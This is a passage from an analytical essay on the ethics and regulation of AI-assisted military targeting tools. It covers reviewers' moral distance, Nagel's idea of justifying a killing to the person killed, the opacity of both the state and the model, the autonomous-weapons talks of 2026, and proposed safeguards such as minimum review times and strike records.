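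These cases show that calm people can kill carelessly on a large scale, but not that calmness caused the killing. In Vietnam, a quota rewarded deaths whatever the soldiers felt, and many of those soldiers were frightened and angry. A surgeon or a judge can work calmly and still care about the person whose life is at stake. The dangerous kind of calm is indifference to the victim, and an army can try to keep revenge out of targeting without encouraging indifference.

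Anger and cold procedure can also combine. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff reported 1,500 attacked targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there weren't 5,000. When told the army did not have that many approved targets, he replied, "I don't care about targets." Ben Daniel, a strong critic of the war, argues that AI then allowed the army to supply the targets. If the account is right, furious leaders could set the pace while officers at their desks calmly approved one name at a time. Arkin's emotionless machine would not have prevented this, because people would still have chosen its threshold and its limit on civilian deaths.

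### Why the worry fits targeting tools better

When an autonomous weapon selects a person, no one reviews the choice, so the work can't dull a reviewer's conscience. Renic and Schwarz think the weapon still affects commanders, operators and programmers, because each handles a technical part of the killing. They may be right, but nobody relies on those people to notice that a particular man has surrendered or that his children are in the room.

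Moral distance weakens the human review that is supposed to make a targeting tool more acceptable than an autonomous weapon. In Tank's interview *Elke Schwarz*, Schwarz says that Lavender and Gospel are not autonomous weapons but still reduce people's part in the decision and erode moral restraint.

Renic and Schwarz cite Cappuccio and colleagues, who argue that autonomous weapons would relieve soldiers of the burden of killing and protect them from moral injury, the lasting distress of having done something they believe is wrong. Someone could conclude that armies should remove the reviewer, since a machine can't become numb. But that would also remove a person who could have second thoughts about a target, and an army worried about the strain on its reviewers' consciences could give them fewer names instead.

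### Distance and drone crews

Artillery let soldiers attack from a distance long before AI, and distance doesn't make an attack wrong by itself. Nor does it reliably prevent guilt or distress. Renic and Schwarz describe Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who had a minor role in the bombing of Hiroshima and suffered immense guilt. Drone crews often work thousands of kilometres from the people they attack. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators in a 2014 study, and 4.3% reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. That was lower than the 10 to 18% the researchers cited for troops returning from deployment, but well above the rate of less than 1% in drone operators' medical records.

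In 2013, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the military medical records of 709 Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. The drone pilots had 25.0 new mental health diagnoses or courses of counselling per 1,000 person-years, compared with 15.9 for the other pilots. After the researchers adjusted for age, deployments, length of service and earlier mental health problems, the rate for drone pilots was about 1.1 times as high, and the difference was not statistically significant.

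Neither study shows that killing caused the distress, since drone crews also work long, irregular shifts, which could explain it. But the results are evidence against the idea that distance alone keeps people from being affected.

A drone crew may watch a man for days, see him with his family, and then see the explosion and its aftermath. A reviewer who approves a list of targets from a name, a sex and a score sees none of this, so evidence about drone crews applies less to reviewers. Renic and Schwarz note that many accounts of drone crews describe intimacy and psychological strain, and that dehumanisation in the drone programme occurred mainly among policymakers. What people see of their victims may therefore matter more than their physical distance from them.

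Distress doesn't always lead to restraint, however. Drone operators who suffered afterwards had often carried out the strikes, and the Israeli officer who knew about the crying baby still cleared the attack. Showing reviewers more of a person's life can help only if they are allowed to refuse a strike.

An army could require reviewers to look at the household before approving an attack, write down why this man should die, and learn the result afterwards. Renic and Schwarz cite John Emery's term for such pauses, "meaningful inefficiencies", which slow the work to leave room for moral thought. But these requirements would probably cause some reviewers to suffer as drone crews do.

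## Whether a killing can be justified to its victims when the recommendation is opaque

During the Vietnam War, Thomas Nagel, whose view of respect Sparrow drew on, suggested that some acts of war are wrong because the attackers could not justify them to the people they attack, however much good the attacks might do (*War and Massacre*, 1972). A reviewer who has to write down why a man should be killed could apply this test by imagining reading the reason aloud to him. If an army attacks a man because an opaque tool gave him a high score, it may have no justification to give him.

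### Reasons about a particular person

Nagel distinguishes interpersonal justifications, which someone could offer to the victim, from administrative ones, which they could offer only to the world at large. A rescuer who leaves a man on a sinking ship can tell him that there was no other way to save the rest. A soldier with a bayonet can tell an enemy, "It's either you or me." But nobody could tell the people of Hiroshima that burning them was necessary to give their government an incentive to surrender. That reason isn't about the people who burned, though it might persuade an official adding up the war's total deaths.

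Nagel thinks hostile treatment needs an interpersonal justification because it is directed at a person. That justification must rest on "something about that person" that makes the treatment appropriate. If a man is throwing grenades, firing at him is a response to what he is doing. Shooting his wife and children to distract him might stop him just as well, but nothing about them justifies it. When attackers have no such reason, he writes, the attack becomes "a purely bureaucratic operation", and the victim is just the easiest means to some goal.

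The reason that justifies a killing to its victim doesn't have to be that the victim deserves to die. Nagel thinks soldiers may kill a reluctant conscript driving a tank towards them, but not a wicked hairdresser who supports the war, because only the conscript is dangerous.

Nagel presents this account as tentative. He admits that a defender of the Hiroshima bombing could insist that a reasonable victim would accept the official's reason. He replies that doing something terrible to a person creates a special relation to them, and that the attacker may have to justify the act by something in that relation.

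### One strike and three justifications

Suppose, with invented figures, that an army uses a model to score every adult in a territory from 0 to 100 and treats anyone above 80 as a fighter. A taxi driver scores 83. He has changed his SIM card four times in a year, and he regularly calls nine men whom the army already lists as fighters. The model weights both facts heavily because fighters often change cards to avoid surveillance and call each other. An officer sees only the driver's name, sex and score, and approves an attack that kills him. In the army's tests of the model, nine in ten people who scored above 80 were fighters.

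The driver may have been a fighter who used the taxi as cover, or a civilian who bought whichever card was cheapest and had nine regular passengers in the armed group. The army could try to justify the killing to him in three ways.

"You were a fighter" is the justification that Nagel's principle requires, because it is about the danger the driver posed. If the driver was a civilian, it is false, even if the officer sincerely believed it. Even if he was a fighter, the officer knew only that he probably was.

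Telling the driver "This was our evidence" is a weaker justification, since changing a SIM card harms nobody. The cards and calls are grounds for believing the army had a reason to attack him, but they are still facts about him. Nagel says hostile attitudes can respond to "real or presumed" characteristics, which leaves room for honest mistakes. A soldier who shot a man after mistaking his camera for a gun could explain this to him, and might have a good excuse even though the killing was a mistake. An officer who knew about the cards and calls, looked for an innocent explanation and found none could give the driver a similar explanation. The officer who approved this attack could not, because he never learned what the evidence was.

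If the army has told the officer the test results, he can offer the justification that its procedure is reliable. That would still be true if the driver was a civilian, since one name in ten was always going to be wrong. But this justification is administrative, because it applies equally to everyone on the list and would be the same if the driver had never owned a phone and the army had confused him with someone else.

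| Justification | If the driver was a fighter | If he was a civilian | Whether an officer who saw only the score could give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You were a fighter" | True | False | Only as a probability |
| "This was our evidence" | Supports the claim that he was a fighter | May excuse an honest mistake, if somebody looked for other explanations | No |
| "Our procedure is reliable" | True of everyone on the list | Still true, but no reason to kill him | Yes, if the army tested the tool |

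So the only justification the officer can offer with confidence isn't about the driver. A defender of the tool could object that it is, because belonging to a group in which nine in ten people are fighters is a fact about him.

But the driver could have answered the evidence by explaining that the SIM cards were cheap and offering to name his passengers. If he had been told only that he scored 83, he could have said only that he must be the tenth man. A reviewer can look for his answers on his behalf, by checking where he buys his cards or why he makes the calls, but only if the reviewer knows which facts need explaining.

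Nagel discusses statistical killing in connection with American attacks on Vietnamese villages. He imagines attackers who bomb a village of 100 people, 20 of whom they believe to be guerrillas, because killing most of the villagers will probably kill most of the guerrillas. He is reluctant to call the civilian deaths a side effect when the attackers didn't try to tell the two groups apart, though he concedes that they could say they were aiming at the area where the guerrillas were. An army that attacks ten men with scores above 80 can expect to kill nine fighters and one civilian, which is a far better ratio, but it can't say that the civilian was merely in the area, because it aimed at him.

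### Two layers of opacity

State secrecy and the opacity of the AI model may each prevent the driver's widow from finding out why he died. The American law professor Ashley Deeks calls this combination a "double black box", a phrase she used in *Predicting Enemies* (Deeks, 2018) and made the title of a 2025 book. Her short Just Security article, *The Double Black Box*, describes secrecy as the outer box and the model as the inner one.

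Armies keep their sources and methods secret from the public as well as from their enemies, so the widow may not even learn who carried out the attack. In *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from the book, Deeks notes that secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to know whether the Defense Department or the CIA conducted a particular American drone strike. The model's opacity is a different obstacle, because even an officer with every security clearance could open the driver's file, find the number 83, and still be unable to learn what produced it.

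Removing either secrecy or the model's complexity would leave the other obstacle in place. If the army replaced the model with a simple checklist that added ten points for every new SIM card, the officer would understand the score, but the widow would still know nothing if the checklist stayed secret. If the army published the model, her lawyer might receive millions of numbers that no expert could turn into a reason.

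The two obstacles also make each other worse. When a government keeps its decisions secret, the public relies on people with clearances, such as congressional committee members, government lawyers and inspectors, to examine the reasons on its behalf. Deeks worries that AI weakens this substitute for public scrutiny. A lawyer can ask a policymaker which factors mattered, but will find it harder to learn which factors affected an algorithm's output or what data a contractor used to train it. If these people can't find the reasons either, the public has nobody to rely on.

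Developers have tried to make AI less opaque by building models that explain themselves, but the explanations can mislead. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, describes an image classifier that marked the parts of a photograph it had relied on. For a picture of a dog, it marked almost the same parts to explain why the image might show a Siberian husky as to explain why it might show a flute. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) also warns that models with explanations can be as opaque as models without them. In a podcast about her book, *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), Deeks says that a system may make up an explanation that seems sensible to people.

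Even an accurate explanation of the score would not answer the widow's question. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) points out that people who ask why a computer rejected their credit card application want reasons that justify the decision, not only an account of its causes. Learning that SIM cards and phone calls raised the driver's score would tell the widow what caused the recommendation, but not why the army thought it right to kill him. A model's explanation helps most when it leads a person back to evidence they can check, so this one would have been useful to the officer before the attack, when he could have investigated the cards and calls.

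### Who is owed an explanation

Philosophers have argued that people have a right to know why powerful institutions treat them as they do. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, begins with Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, whom officials arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge. She bases the right on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to influence the rules they live under, adjust their behaviour to them and challenge mistakes. This ability matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't avoid. She thinks such institutions must not make decisions that can seriously harm people through opaque procedures that leave them unable to understand how to comply with the rules.

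Vredenburgh's examples are mostly employers, lenders and government offices, but the driver's position resembles Josef K.'s. He could not avoid the army's surveillance, and his life depended on the result. If he was a civilian who took no part in the fighting, he had obeyed the published rule, since the law of armed conflict protects such civilians. But the army in effect applied a different rule, the threshold, and he had no way of knowing that buying cheap SIM cards brought him closer to it.

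Her argument is much harder to extend to enemy fighters. An army that told people how to lower their scores would be teaching fighters to avoid attack, which it has no duty to do. Nor can it hold a hearing before each attack, and Vredenburgh says that an explanation can't overturn a decision when there is no way to appeal. The right to an explanation fits best where an army controls a territory and its residents have to live by its rules. *No right to an explanation* denies that people usually have this right even for specific bureaucratic decisions, but its claim covers only most cases, and few bureaucratic decisions are lethal.

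Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that those in power owe explanations mainly to the political community that authorises them, and only partly to the individuals they affect. Citizens must be able to find out whether officials followed proper procedures and had the authority to act. Lazar says an army that uses AI against its adversaries doesn't have to explain its decisions to them, but should explain those decisions in a secure setting to the elected representatives of the civilians it protects, because it acts in those civilians' name.

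This would let a parliamentary committee find out that officers were approving scores without seeing any evidence. But the people harmed in Lazar's example are adversaries, and a civilian taxi driver is not. The committee also answers to voters, who benefit if the tool finds fighters and may care much less if it kills foreigners by mistake. On this view, the army owes the driver's widow nothing directly.

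Nagel's principle covers more people than a right to an explanation does, because it depends only on what the attackers do to someone. It protects enemy soldiers and foreign civilians, whether or not they share any institutions with the attackers. But it also demands less, because the attackers must have a reason they could offer the victim but don't have to deliver it. An enemy fighter therefore has no claim to see his file, but the army must have had a reason that was about him. The relatives of a dead civilian have a stronger case for disclosure, because they can't otherwise tell whether the army had such a reason or was only following a score.

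### Secret informers, silent soldiers and accurate tools

Defenders of opaque tools can reply that intelligence from people is secret too, and that a man's family may never learn that an informer's report led to his death. Secrecy is therefore not an objection specific to AI. But if an informer reported that the man carried rockets, the army has a reason for killing him, even if it keeps that reason secret. When an officer approves a strike based on an opaque score, there may be no reason specific to the man that anyone could reveal.

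People can also give false explanations that they sincerely believe. Deeks accepts this, but points out that Congress can summon a cabinet secretary and keep asking questions if the first answers seem unreasonable. Lazar adds that an institution can explain an official's decision without access to the official's private thoughts, by showing which procedure the official followed, what evidence the official used, and whether the institution treated similar cases alike.

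Nagel's principle doesn't require soldiers to explain themselves to the people they kill, and they rarely do. Nagel compares hostile acts to surgery, which doctors could justify to a patient face to face even though they often operate while the patient is unconscious. A sniper who fires from 800 metres says nothing to the victim, but he could truthfully say that he fired because the victim was aiming at his unit. The officer who approved the attack on the taxi driver would have no comparable reason to give the driver.

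A harder claim to answer is that a reliable opaque tool may spare more innocent people than a poor transparent one. Suppose a transparent checklist and an opaque model each list 1,000 people, including 300 civilians on the checklist's list and 50 on the model's. An army that attacked everyone listed would kill 250 more civilians using the checklist than using the model. The army's ability to explain its mistakes would be little comfort to those civilians' families.

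Lazar discusses the medical version of this argument, in which patients prefer the treatment that works best even if nobody knows why it works. He replies that medicine differs from many other uses of power because doctors can verify the treatment in trials, patients have good reasons to trust them, and both want the patient to recover. In war, an army often can't find out whether the people it killed were fighters, so it may not know whether the model's list contains 50 civilians or 300. The people on the list have no reason to trust the army, and their interests conflict with its own.

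But a good enough test might establish the figure of 50, which would make Lazar's reply much weaker. The army could still combine the model with a real review and attack only when reviewers find independent evidence. Suppose reviewers could confirm 700 of the 950 fighters on the model's list and would wrongly confirm 5 of the 50 civilians. The army would then have a reason specific to each of the 705 people it attacked, though five of those reasons would be mistaken.

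The drawback is that the army would leave 250 fighters alone, and some of them might go on to kill people. It could try to keep watching them but wouldn't always succeed. Nagel thinks people in extreme circumstances may have no choice but to break his principle, though they still can't claim that what they did to the victim was justified. If an army could prevent a massacre only by attacking people because of their scores, he might accept that it had to. Destroying a rocket squad a week earlier seems a much weaker reason.

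Reviewers can correct a model without understanding it. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) imagine an opaque system that marks an unarmed person as a threat. A security officer watches the footage, sees that the person has no weapon, and takes no further action, which prevents the harm even though the officer never learns why the system was wrong.

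In his earlier article, Wood argues that soldiers mainly need to be able to predict how a system will behave, which they learn by training with it, and that explanations are more useful to its designers. He compares such systems to military animals. The comparison supports independent checking, because a handler whose dog reacts to a suitcase needs to open the suitcase but doesn't need to know what the dog smelled. But Wood is concerned with what users need. A soldier's well-founded confidence in a tool may make its use responsible, but it isn't a reason the soldier could offer the person attacked.

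### What an army could disclose after a strike

An army that has a reason for each attack can record it at the time and release parts of it later. It first has to record whether software was involved. The American military could not establish this for the 2024 strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

Lazar's list of what citizens need to know about a computer-assisted decision is a good basis for these records. It includes the rule officials applied, the data they used, what each person contributed, who authorised them, and whether the result was robust, meaning that a small change in the data would not have reversed it. Investigators could test robustness by running the tool again. If the driver's score fell from 83 to 78 when they entered two new SIM cards instead of four, they would know that the other two cards had put him on the list.

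They could do this only if the army had kept a copy of the tool as it was on the day of the strike. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain models within weeks or months, and that some systems can rewrite their own programs while operating, so nobody can be certain afterwards which code was running. Rerunning a saved copy would also give better evidence than an explanation generated by the software, which Deeks warns may be made up.

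| Recipient | What the army could provide | What it could reasonably withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators with security clearance | The saved tool, the person's data and score, the threshold and who chose it, what the approver saw, and any other evidence | Nothing relevant to the strike |
| The family | Whether the army carried out the attack, whether software nominated the person, what the army believed about them and whether it still believes it | Informers' names and details that would help fighters avoid detection |
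| The public | How many strikes began with software, how many of the people attacked were civilians, and how the army found out | Personal data and the exact threshold |

The driver's widow could use this information to give the explanation that nobody asked her husband for. Vredenburgh thinks people who face complicated institutions need free experts and advocates, and a widow challenging a foreign army would need them more than most. The army can't reverse the attack, but it could compensate her and correct its records, which could protect other people. If the army leaves the driver in its database as a dead fighter, everyone who used to call him still has a suspicious contact, so his brother's score may be higher.

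The public needs an error rate that gives the share of civilians among the people attacked, and the army would have to say who decided they were civilians. It would also have to count separately the deaths it can't classify, instead of assuming they were fighters. But an error rate can only support the claim that the procedure is reliable, and a family needs to know what the army believed about their relative.

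Governments can release more than they usually do. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, notes that the US Congress has required the government to review important rulings of its secret surveillance court for release. The published versions, often redacted, have shown the public how some surveillance programmes work and whether agencies followed the rules. A US memorandum of October 2024 required national security agencies to compile annual lists of AI systems with a high impact on rights and safety, but not to publish them. Patel suggests releasing unclassified summaries, though she is not optimistic that secretive agencies will volunteer much.

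Outside experts could also test a tool without publishing its details. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, favours evaluation by a reputable third party. Such a test could establish a tool's error rate, but not what an officer knew about a particular target. If the target's file contains only a name and a score, investigators who read it would find that nobody had a reason for the killing that they could have given him.

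## Whether rules for autonomous weapons should also cover targeting tools

Few armies are likely to let outsiders test their targeting tools or read their strike files unless a rule requires it. Governments have been discussing rules for autonomous weapons since 2014, but they mostly discuss targeting tools separately, as do some of the organisations that want strict limits on both. Someone who thinks the dignity, responsibility and judgment objections apply to both technologies might instead expect one set of rules to cover them.

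### Why the Geneva talks leave most tools out

Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, trace the international talks on autonomous weapons to warnings from campaigners and UN human rights experts, including Heyns, between 2010 and 2013. The autonomous weapons of that time caused little public concern, so governments focused on future weapons. In 2013, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and in 2016 they set up the expert group that has met since. Dorsey, Bo and colleagues (2025), in a submission to the UN Secretary-General, say this process is one reason the debate about AI in war has centred on weapons.

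Most targeting tools fall outside the talks on autonomous weapons because they apply no force themselves and a person approves each attack. Using AI doesn't bring a tool into the talks either. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the group has mostly treated AI as not essential to its subject, since a weapon can be autonomous without it. Some people count landmines as autonomous weapons, for example.

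A rule that defines autonomous weapons by the absence of human intervention is easy to evade. Suppose a treaty bans drones that find and attack vehicles in towns on their own. A manufacturer adds a button that the operator has three seconds to press when a marker flashes on the screen. A person now formally approves every attack, so the treaty no longer covers the drone. Even a government that worries only about autonomous weapons therefore has a reason to define what human approval must involve.

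### The decision of November 2026

The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, and the convention's parties met in Geneva that November to decide what should follow. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. Before the meeting, The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States and Russia looked set to oppose such negotiations.

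Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened during the week. A clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By early Saturday, 21 November, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without settling whether it would be legally binding.

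This outcome makes it unlikely that the same forum will regulate targeting tools soon. According to ABC News, armies have not yet widely deployed weapons that choose their own targets. But the United States used Maven heavily in the war on Iran. A government that won't agree to negotiate limits on those weapons is unlikely to accept limits on software it already relies on.

### What the UN and the Red Cross have said about military AI

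The UN General Assembly has opened a separate discussion of military AI. In December 2024, it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, which he summarised in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (United Nations, 2025). A resolution of December 2025 led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. They reached no consensus, though most thought further consultations would be useful. Russia opposed any binding measure, and the United States did not attend.

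The United States has preferred voluntary commitments, and in 2023 it launched a nonbinding political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Human Rights Watch objects that the abstract language about "responsibility" in such initiatives could obscure governments' existing duties under international law. Israel's military defends its tools by pointing to its procedures, which it says require analysts to check each target independently. A new rule requiring the same check would make little difference unless officers were skipping it and somebody could find out.

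The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treats autonomous weapons and targeting tools differently. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and on those whose effects users can't understand, predict and explain. It would allow other autonomous weapons only within limits on their targets, area, duration and number of attacks. For decision-support software, the ICRC offers 16 preliminary recommendations instead. It thinks well-designed tools could protect civilians, for example by warning forces that civilians are nearby or by recognising protective emblems.

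The ICRC is sceptical of promises that new technology will make war more humane. Its chief legal officer, Cordula Droege, recalled in the ICRC's *UN Security Council* statement of September 2025 that promoters had described chemical weapons as more benign than artillery in the First World War. But she asked for a treaty only on autonomous weapons, and for "structured discussions" on military AI generally. In August 2026, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General warned that the world was close to crossing a moral red line, "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" (ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). The title of Spoljaric's address to the Security Council on 24 November, three days after the Geneva decision, extends the demand for human control to every "weapon, technology or method of war" (ICRC, 2026), which is broad enough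 to cover targeting tools.

The ICRC finds it ethically unacceptable for a weapon to select a person, but accepts software that recommends a person as a target. These positions are consistent only if someone really assesses the recommendation. The ICRC recognises that the user may become a "human rubber stamp", and it wants a ban on feeding a tool's recommendations directly into weapons that attack people autonomously.

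### Applying "meaningful human control" to a tool

Campaigners and many governments say people must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, a phrase the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) used during the November conference. People exercise this control over an autonomous weapon mostly by setting limits before launch and having the means to stop it.

These measures don't apply neatly to targeting tools. If control means only that a person can prevent each attack, every tool meets the standard, including one whose user spends 20 seconds on a name. Human Rights Watch's more demanding version extends control to speed and scale and requires the work to stay within users' "cognitive capacities". The ICRC adds that users should be able to challenge the output and that the software shouldn't overwhelm them with information. The nearest equivalent to limiting how many attacks a weapon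 may make would be limiting how many names one reviewer may handle in a shift.

### The case for common rules

The British organisation Article 36 argues in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* that autonomous weapons and AI targeting tools both undermine a legal system built around "moments of morally engaged human decision-making". It wants armies to stop using AI to generate or recommend targets until international rules are in place, and it wants those rules to prevent AI from being the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions.

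Human Rights Watch makes a similar demand. Its briefing for the June 2026 meeting calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. Before lifting it, governments would have to ensure that:

- the data is reliable and nobody gathered it in violation of human rights
- people keep meaningful control, including over speed and scale
- no life-and-death decision is automated in practice
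- users can predict and explain what the systems do, and investigators can trace it.

Both organisations want an autonomous weapons treaty and different but equally serious rules for targeting tools. Neither asks governments to include the tools in the treaty.

The ICRC says a tool's output must never be the *sole* basis for a legal assessment. An officer who checked only that the person on Lavender's list was a man could claim to meet that standard, because the target's sex was a second piece of information. Article 36's standard, that the output must not be the *primary* basis, would rule this out because the officer relied almost entirely on the score. But it is hard to measure how much weight an officer gave each piece of evidence. A clearer rule would require evidence from outside the tool that could have shown the recommendation to be wrong, such as a photograph of the man repairing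 a pump. Confirming his sex would not be enough.

A moratorium would also stop armies from using tools that help. Article 36 replies that "imagined benefits" shouldn't outweigh the civilian harm seen in actual wars. The evidence on either side is weak, as the figures from Somalia showed, and a moratorium would require armies to prove that the software helps before using it. That is a fair demand for tools that score people, because the mistakes are lethal and often hard to discover. It is harder to justify for software that marks tanks in satellite images, because a reviewer can check the image.

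### The case for separate rules

Military software has many uses that have little to do with killing, such as predicting when trucks will break down. Human Rights Watch says that "AI in the military domain" covers very different applications that need different responses. A system's autonomy is also a poor guide to its danger. In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn (2025) points out that a robot planning its own path is generally uncontroversial, while using facial recognition to identify possible human targets is deeply controversial.

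Targeting tools are also hard to define. A rule for "software that influences attacks" would cover weather forecasts and digital maps, while one for "software that recommends targets" might miss a program that its owner calls a database. The best definition would probably be based on use, covering any software whose output can lead an army to consider a particular person or object for attack, whatever the product is called. That would include Gospel, and Lavender if the officers' account is right, but not a program for ordering spare parts.

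The laws of war leave room for more specific rules on targeting tools. They require the people who use the software to verify targets, but they don't specify how long a reviewer needs or what an army must record. Some argue that existing law is enough, but it applies to autonomous weapons too, and the ICRC still wants a treaty on them.

Blanchard and Bruun set out three options. Governments could add targeting tools to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process for them, or take no specific approach to them. They think the similarities and differences between the two technologies could justify any of these, and that the choice will depend on political and institutional will. They recommend that governments consider whether a separate process is needed, use what they have learned about human oversight from the weapons talks, and commission research on the problems specific to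 targeting tools.

Adding targeting tools to the Geneva talks would bring in diplomats with long experience of these questions, but any party could veto the result. A new process could choose different voting rules, but might spend years repeating old arguments about human control. Blanchard and Goussac conclude that governments may be missing a chance to connect the two discussions. They recommend that policy on autonomous weapons take account of the risks common to all uses of AI in decisions to use force.

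The most practical approach is to agree on a shared minimum for autonomous weapons and targeting tools, and keep the detailed rules separate. The minimum would define what counts as a human decision, which would also prevent a drone manufacturer from evading a treaty by adding a button for a human to press. Limits on area and duration would apply only to autonomous weapons, and rules on reviewing target lists would apply to targeting tools.

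### Which safeguards answer which objection

| Safeguard | Objection it mainly addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from outside the tool that could contradict it | Dignity, because someone has to consider the particular person | Whether killing him is worthwhile |
| Minimum checking time, or a limit on names per reviewer | Judgment | Whether the reviewer has any useful evidence |
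| Records of what the approver saw and how long they had | Responsibility, and justification to victims | Whether anyone will release them |
| Testing, and retesting after changes | Responsibility, because commanders then know the error rate | Whether anyone considers the particular person |
| Right to refuse the military use of one's data | None of the three; it addresses surveillance | How anyone could enforce it against an enemy army |

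The ICRC recommends "tactical patience", deliberately slowing down at certain points to leave time for thought, but it doesn't propose a minimum review time. A fixed minimum would be easier to enforce. If every name needed an hour of review, ten reviewers working eight hours each could approve at most 80 names a day. A commander could still lower the tool's threshold to get a longer list, but that would no longer lead to more attacks. An officer could leave a file open for an hour without reading it, so the rule would also have to require independent evidence.

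A minimum review time would reduce the speed that armies want from these tools. Human Rights Watch cites Project ASGARD, a British prototype that its promoters presented as a way to cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. Some attacks have to be fast, since a ship can't take an hour to review each incoming missile. The ICRC's proposals for autonomous weapons already separate those that target people from those that target objects, and a rule for tools could do the same. An hour of review would be reasonable for each listed person who poses no immediate threat, while incoming missiles and drones would be exempt.

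Records help most with the responsibility objection, since investigators can use them to tell a careless officer from an overloaded one. The ICRC also wants a review after each use of a tool, and a procedure for suspending it when reviewers find problems. These measures would help when a careful officer relied on wrong evidence. Even if nobody was to blame for the first death, commanders who knew about the tool's fault and kept using it would be to blame for later deaths.

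Article 36's proposed right to refuse the use of one's data is the least suited to addressing the three objections. Fighters would be the first to refuse, and a civilian in occupied territory has no realistic way to make an enemy army comply. The right could have more effect on technology companies, which Article 36 also wants to bind.

An army could adopt most of these safeguards without a treaty. Human Rights Watch recommends that governments state in their military doctrine how they will keep protecting civilians when they use AI. The usual objection to acting alone is that an army that spends an hour on each name will lose to one that spends 20 seconds. That may be a serious concern in a war between major powers, but it is much less of one in a campaign like the one in Somalia, where Al Shabaab had no comparable system.
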